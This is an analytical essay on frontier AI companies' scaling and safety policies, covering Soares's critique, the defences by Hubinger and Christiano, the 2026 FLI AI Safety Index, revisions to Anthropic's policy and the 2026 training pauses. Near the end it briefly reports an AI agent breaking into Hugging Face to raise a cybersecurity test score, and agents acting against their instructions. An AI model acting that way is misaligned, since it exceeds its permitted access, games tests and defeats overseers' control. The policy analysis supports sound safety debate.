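Soares agreed with Gray that the comparison between the top two companies would mostly depend on how OpenAI's Risk-Informed Development Policy turned out. The policy also affected OpenAI's CFI score, as reviewers took off points because OpenAI had not made clear whether it would set risk thresholds in advance, add safeguards at each one and prepare to pause.

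OpenAI published the document as the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) confirms the date. OpenAI also added the new name to its response to the British government. In the framework, OpenAI committed in advance to what it would do at the highest level of risk. This weakens Soares's reason for preferring Anthropic, which had left its own higher levels undefined. OpenAI was also only seven points behind Anthropic in the CFI review, and the new framework addressed at least some of the practices on which it had lost points.

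OpenAI has since changed which risks it tracks. In October 2023 it named four: cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* focuses on three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. In 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to meet regulators' requirements. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks it covers.

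### Judging what companies do

Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from written answers alone, unless a company disputed the request or wrote something plainly foolish. For example, he asked whether it mattered that one company's maximum reward for reporting flaws was $15,000 and another's was $20,000 (the figures in Microsoft's and OpenAI's answers). He thought a meaningful evaluation would have to consider companies' track records and other statements, as he and Soares had tried to do to some degree. This was one reason Soares's panel of actuaries interested him.

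The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, comes closer to what Gray had in mind. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about against absolute standards, using their own judgment to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

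| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The index omits Amazon and Microsoft but puts the other four companies that Soares ranked in the same order as he did. Soares placed OpenAI close behind Anthropic, with DeepMind far behind both, but in the index OpenAI is slightly nearer to DeepMind than to Anthropic. Meta is no longer last, mainly because the index includes companies that the British government did not ask for policies in 2023.

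The last column is closest to Soares's question because it covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Six of the nine companies got an F, the grade he would have given them all, and the panel judged even the more constructive efforts "entirely inadequate". The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause, which supports Gray's doubts about judging a company by what it has written.

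The graders may have been inclined to agree with Soares. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which releases its models' weights, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Meta could have made the same objection to the 2023 rankings.

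Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, so the Future of Life Institute could not grade it in the index. Gray thought Anthropic and OpenAI were weaker in this area. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

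## Can scaling be responsible?

Soares wrote under the government's first heading, "There is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now", so he gave every company an F. Others who worried about the same dangers thought a good scaling policy was the most practical route to a pause.

### Soares's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Any technical work that brings AI smarter than people closer carries an unacceptable risk.
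2. Scaling frontier models is work of this kind, so no company can currently do it responsibly, whatever its policy.
3. Companies should still write down when they would pause, as a first step towards not advancing at all.
4. But they have the default the wrong way round. They scale unless something stops them, when they should hold still unless they have a strong reason to scale.

Most of Soares's argument depends on the claim that all scaling is too dangerous, which he stated without defending. His call to reverse the default requires much weaker assumptions, since someone who thinks the risk is moderate and the tests are unreliable could also want companies to pause scaling until they have a good reason to continue.

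Soares wanted developers to promise not to increase capabilities or computing power "unless we really need to", and to list what would count as a need. Instead, the most conscientious companies gave vague conditions for stopping. He called this "a clear recipe for disaster", though a more dignified one than scaling recklessly without admitting to any problem.

The two rules give the same answer when a test clearly reveals a danger that nothing could justify. They can differ when the tests are inconclusive. In an invented example, a company wants to train a model with four times the effective compute of its current one. The current model answers most written questions about dangerous biology, so the company runs a laboratory trial to see whether it also helps beginners with the practical work. Of the 50 beginners who use the model, 12 complete the task, compared with 8 of the 50 who work without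 it. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the results are also consistent with the model more than doubling the success rate.

The company trains the new model under "scale unless a danger sign appears", because the trial has not shown a danger. Under "do not scale unless we really need to", it does not train the model, because it first has to name a need and wanting a better product would not count.

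A commenter under the essay welcomed this as a shift in the burden of proof, requiring developers to show that a model is safe. Soares's rule is slightly different because it allows developers to scale only if they need to. Under the commenter's version, a developer could scale as soon as it had shown that the model was safe, even if it had no need to.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also preferred to call the idea a change of baseline. He described Soares as "the world's toughest crowd" but adopted the reversed default for models at ASL-4 and above. He wanted policies for these models to state what would justify taking the risk, as well as the precautions. His possible justifications included a rival that was substantially ahead, a specific need for a stronger model in alignment research, and proof that the new model would be safe. The exception for rivals could undo much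 of the rule, because in a close race several companies could claim that someone else was pulling ahead and then scale much as before.

### The case for scaling policies

Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano both defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) before Soares published his essay. Hubinger had spent three years at MIRI before becoming a researcher at Anthropic, where he helped draft the company's policy. He called RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and can ask companies and governments to write that condition into a policy. In his view, a general call for a pause gives them nothing specific to adopt.

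Hubinger also supported scaling policies for political reasons. He argued that companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones, so they are more likely to accept strict rules for models that do not exist yet. Early successes also bring influence that makes later ones easier, and once most companies follow a standard voluntarily, a government can see what to require of the rest. He sympathised with people who wanted a permanent stop but did not think it was realistic yet. He thought the best way to get one was still through scaling policies whose thresholds were essentially impossible to meet.

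Hubinger's plan relied on the distinction between capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and safety evaluations, which test whether it would try. He thought careful researchers could already do capability evaluations reliably. Nobody knew how to do a safety evaluation for a model that might be able to seize power, so he wanted policies to leave that part explicitly blank. Companies would have to stop at that point until they understood the inner workings of their models well enough to specify the evaluation.

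One commenter feared that researchers would settle for whatever they could already measure. The commenter compared this to neuroscience, where people run many experiments on attention but admit privately that they still have no idea what it is. Hubinger replied that he had said explicitly which tests did not exist, and that every hopeful plan had to assume a solution to some unsolved problem.

Capability tests have since proved less reliable than Hubinger expected. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic was in much the same position as the company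 in the invented example. It responded to the unclear results by adding safeguards, which is more cautious than waiting for a clear sign of danger, but it kept building stronger models.

Christiano, an alignment researcher who had advised Anthropic on its tests, agreed with Soares on more points than Hubinger did. He thought an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world, and that a long, global and well-enforced pause that also covered some computing hardware would reduce the risk significantly more than scaling policies could. But he did not expect governments to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. He thought a pause in the West alone might backfire, because chips would keep accumulating and development might move to countries with laxer rules. He considered the current risk low enough that a developer could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for noticing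 and reacting to danger.

Christiano estimated that very good policies could reduce the risk perhaps tenfold. Another commenter found this "wild", since a policy might gain only a few years and alignment could take far longer to solve. Christiano answered that he was imagining international regulation, in a world that had halted a $10 trillion industry for years over safety concerns. His estimate is therefore weak evidence about the voluntary policies of 2023. He also accepted that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it caused a 1% risk of extinction.

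Christiano was optimistic partly because he expected strong signs of danger to appear before a catastrophe. If the signs are weak or come too late, a policy of waiting for them gives much less protection, and Soares's default becomes more attractive.

Both men wanted governments to make such policies compulsory. So did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told the summit that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". This has partly come true. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and write that these have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. But according to Anthropic, the new rules require developers to create and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, whereas Hubinger had hoped for laws that would block a company from scaling until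 it passed the necessary tests.

### Did Anthropic's policy say when it would stop?

Readers of Soares's essay on LessWrong argued about how much Anthropic had promised. One commenter considered its policy much better than OpenAI's because it had concrete tests and commitments. Another thought this overstated the policy and quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka had pointed out that Anthropic promised only to put certain security measures in place before continuing, so no test result would make it stop for long if it was confident it could put them in place.

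Soares thought Anthropic's promise about ASL-4 was even looser. He argued that Anthropic could keep it by publishing a short post that defined ASL-4, named an improved version of its existing alignment method and promised better security. He wanted commitments that outsiders could check, such as a promise to continue only after solving a particular open problem in alignment, or after an independent team had confirmed that stealing the model would cost a state at least a stated sum.

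A defender of the policy replied that a conditional pause is supposed to work this way, since it gives companies a reason to prepare their safeguards early and so avoid pausing. The defender agreed that the ASL-4 part was "an IOU", but thought it sensible to write the rules gradually because nobody could see far ahead.

By the end, the two agreed on what the policy said. Anthropic would not scale past models that substantially increased the risk of misuse, if it could identify them, until it had better security and had published its plan for ASL-4. They still disagreed about whether to call this concrete. The critic conceded that the security requirements might be harder to meet than they looked, because a prediction market put the chance of Anthropic pausing for at least a month at 35%.

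They also discussed whether developers should have to prove that their models are safe. The defender thought they probably should, but saw a problem. Researchers might need to build a more capable model to get evidence that such models are safe, and the rule would forbid them to build it until they had that evidence. This problem would matter much less to Soares, who wanted the work to stop anyway, than to people who want safe work to continue.

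Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion to the critic's by separating release from training. He considered Anthropic's commitments on release firm, because the company would let people use a model only after meeting specified standards. He considered its commitments on training weak, because it would pause only until it had installed security measures, which it could do at any time. These precautions might stop thieves and malicious customers, but they would not help if a model was dangerous to train or test. He therefore thought "deployment policy" would be a more accurate name than "scaling policy".

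Soares also wanted probabilities instead of words such as "unlikely", and he worried about the clause that let Anthropic declare a test too cautious and write another. He judged the policy as if he did not trust Anthropic, because less trustworthy developers might copy it. For the same reason, he wanted outside oversight whenever a company loosened its commitments.

### How Anthropic changed its commitments

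Anthropic loosened some of its safety commitments within about a year. In October 2024, it reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer, and that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It also began testing every six months instead of every three, partly to avoid rushed work.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It later wrote that it had done so at a reasonable cost, and did not mention a pause. Both sides on LessWrong would have predicted this, the defender because early preparation makes a pause unnecessary and the critic because Anthropic could simply meet the requirements. But Anthropic also narrowed the security standard that month, in a revision it called minor. It no longer had to protect ASL-3 models from sophisticated insiders or from insiders working for a state, whereas the earlier standard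 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this language in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Since the second version, the commitment had already included an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

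Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic previously planned for strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors did not match them. Under the new version, it plans for weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay development in some circumstances while it is ahead, but it may resume once it has lost its lead. Anthropic also kept its existing ASL-3 protections. Still, Soares had wanted companies to make caution the default, and this change went in the opposite direction.

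Anthropic gave three reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that its highest standard for protecting model weights was not currently possible. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because this would require expensive safeguards or even a pause.

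Events that February show how a company that sets its own thresholds can move them just as they begin to matter. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. If a model had crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, it dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The timing does not prove that Anthropic wanted to avoid the obligation, and the company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

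The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July and keeps the new approach. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

Mowshowitz criticized the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he thought saying so was more honest than silently breaking them later. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but became more positive, mainly because Anthropic would publish more about its risks and plans. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without also publishing more.

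A company that pauses alone could also limit its losses. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that a leading developer stop training frontier models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if no other developer pauses. He was answering the writer Scott Alexander, but his proposal also weakens Anthropic's argument, because a developer that pauses this way does not have to leave frontier development to less careful rivals.

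### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did pause training in 2026, but their reasons had little to do with the thresholds in Anthropic's original policy. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced his company to pause. An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. By early September, Anthropic had also announced a training pause. Fortune (2026) reported that agents from both companies had taken real-world actions against their instructions.

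On 30 November, Anthropic announced another delay, this time without an incident prompting it. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted better security and alignment before it trained its next generation of models. It had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security.

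In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it still paused at least twice by the end of the year. This supports Soares's view that a company's behaviour matters more than its written answers.

Anthropic's latest delay, a six-week pause in pretraining, may not achieve much. Archimedes, a LessWrong commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time on later stages of training. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and Soares's objection covered that research too.

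These events also don't show whether scaling was unacceptably dangerous. Amodei still thinks that a complete stop is "both infeasible and undesirable" and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also doubts that careful operations can make the risk acceptable, and calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

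Another commenter on LessWrong, RogerDearnaley, used rough numbers to defend Anthropic's decision to continue. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet. The conclusion also depends on how Anthropic affects the race. If Anthropic has an even chance of developing it first, its participation raises the overall chance of AI going well from 60% to 70%. But if competing with Anthropic also makes everyone less careful and lowers that chance by ten points, the benefit disappears.

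Soares would reject both options, since even the better one leaves a 20% chance of disaster. He wanted governments to stop all the companies, so that no one would have to choose between the two options. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Unless that happens, it will continue, which is the default that Soares wanted to reverse.
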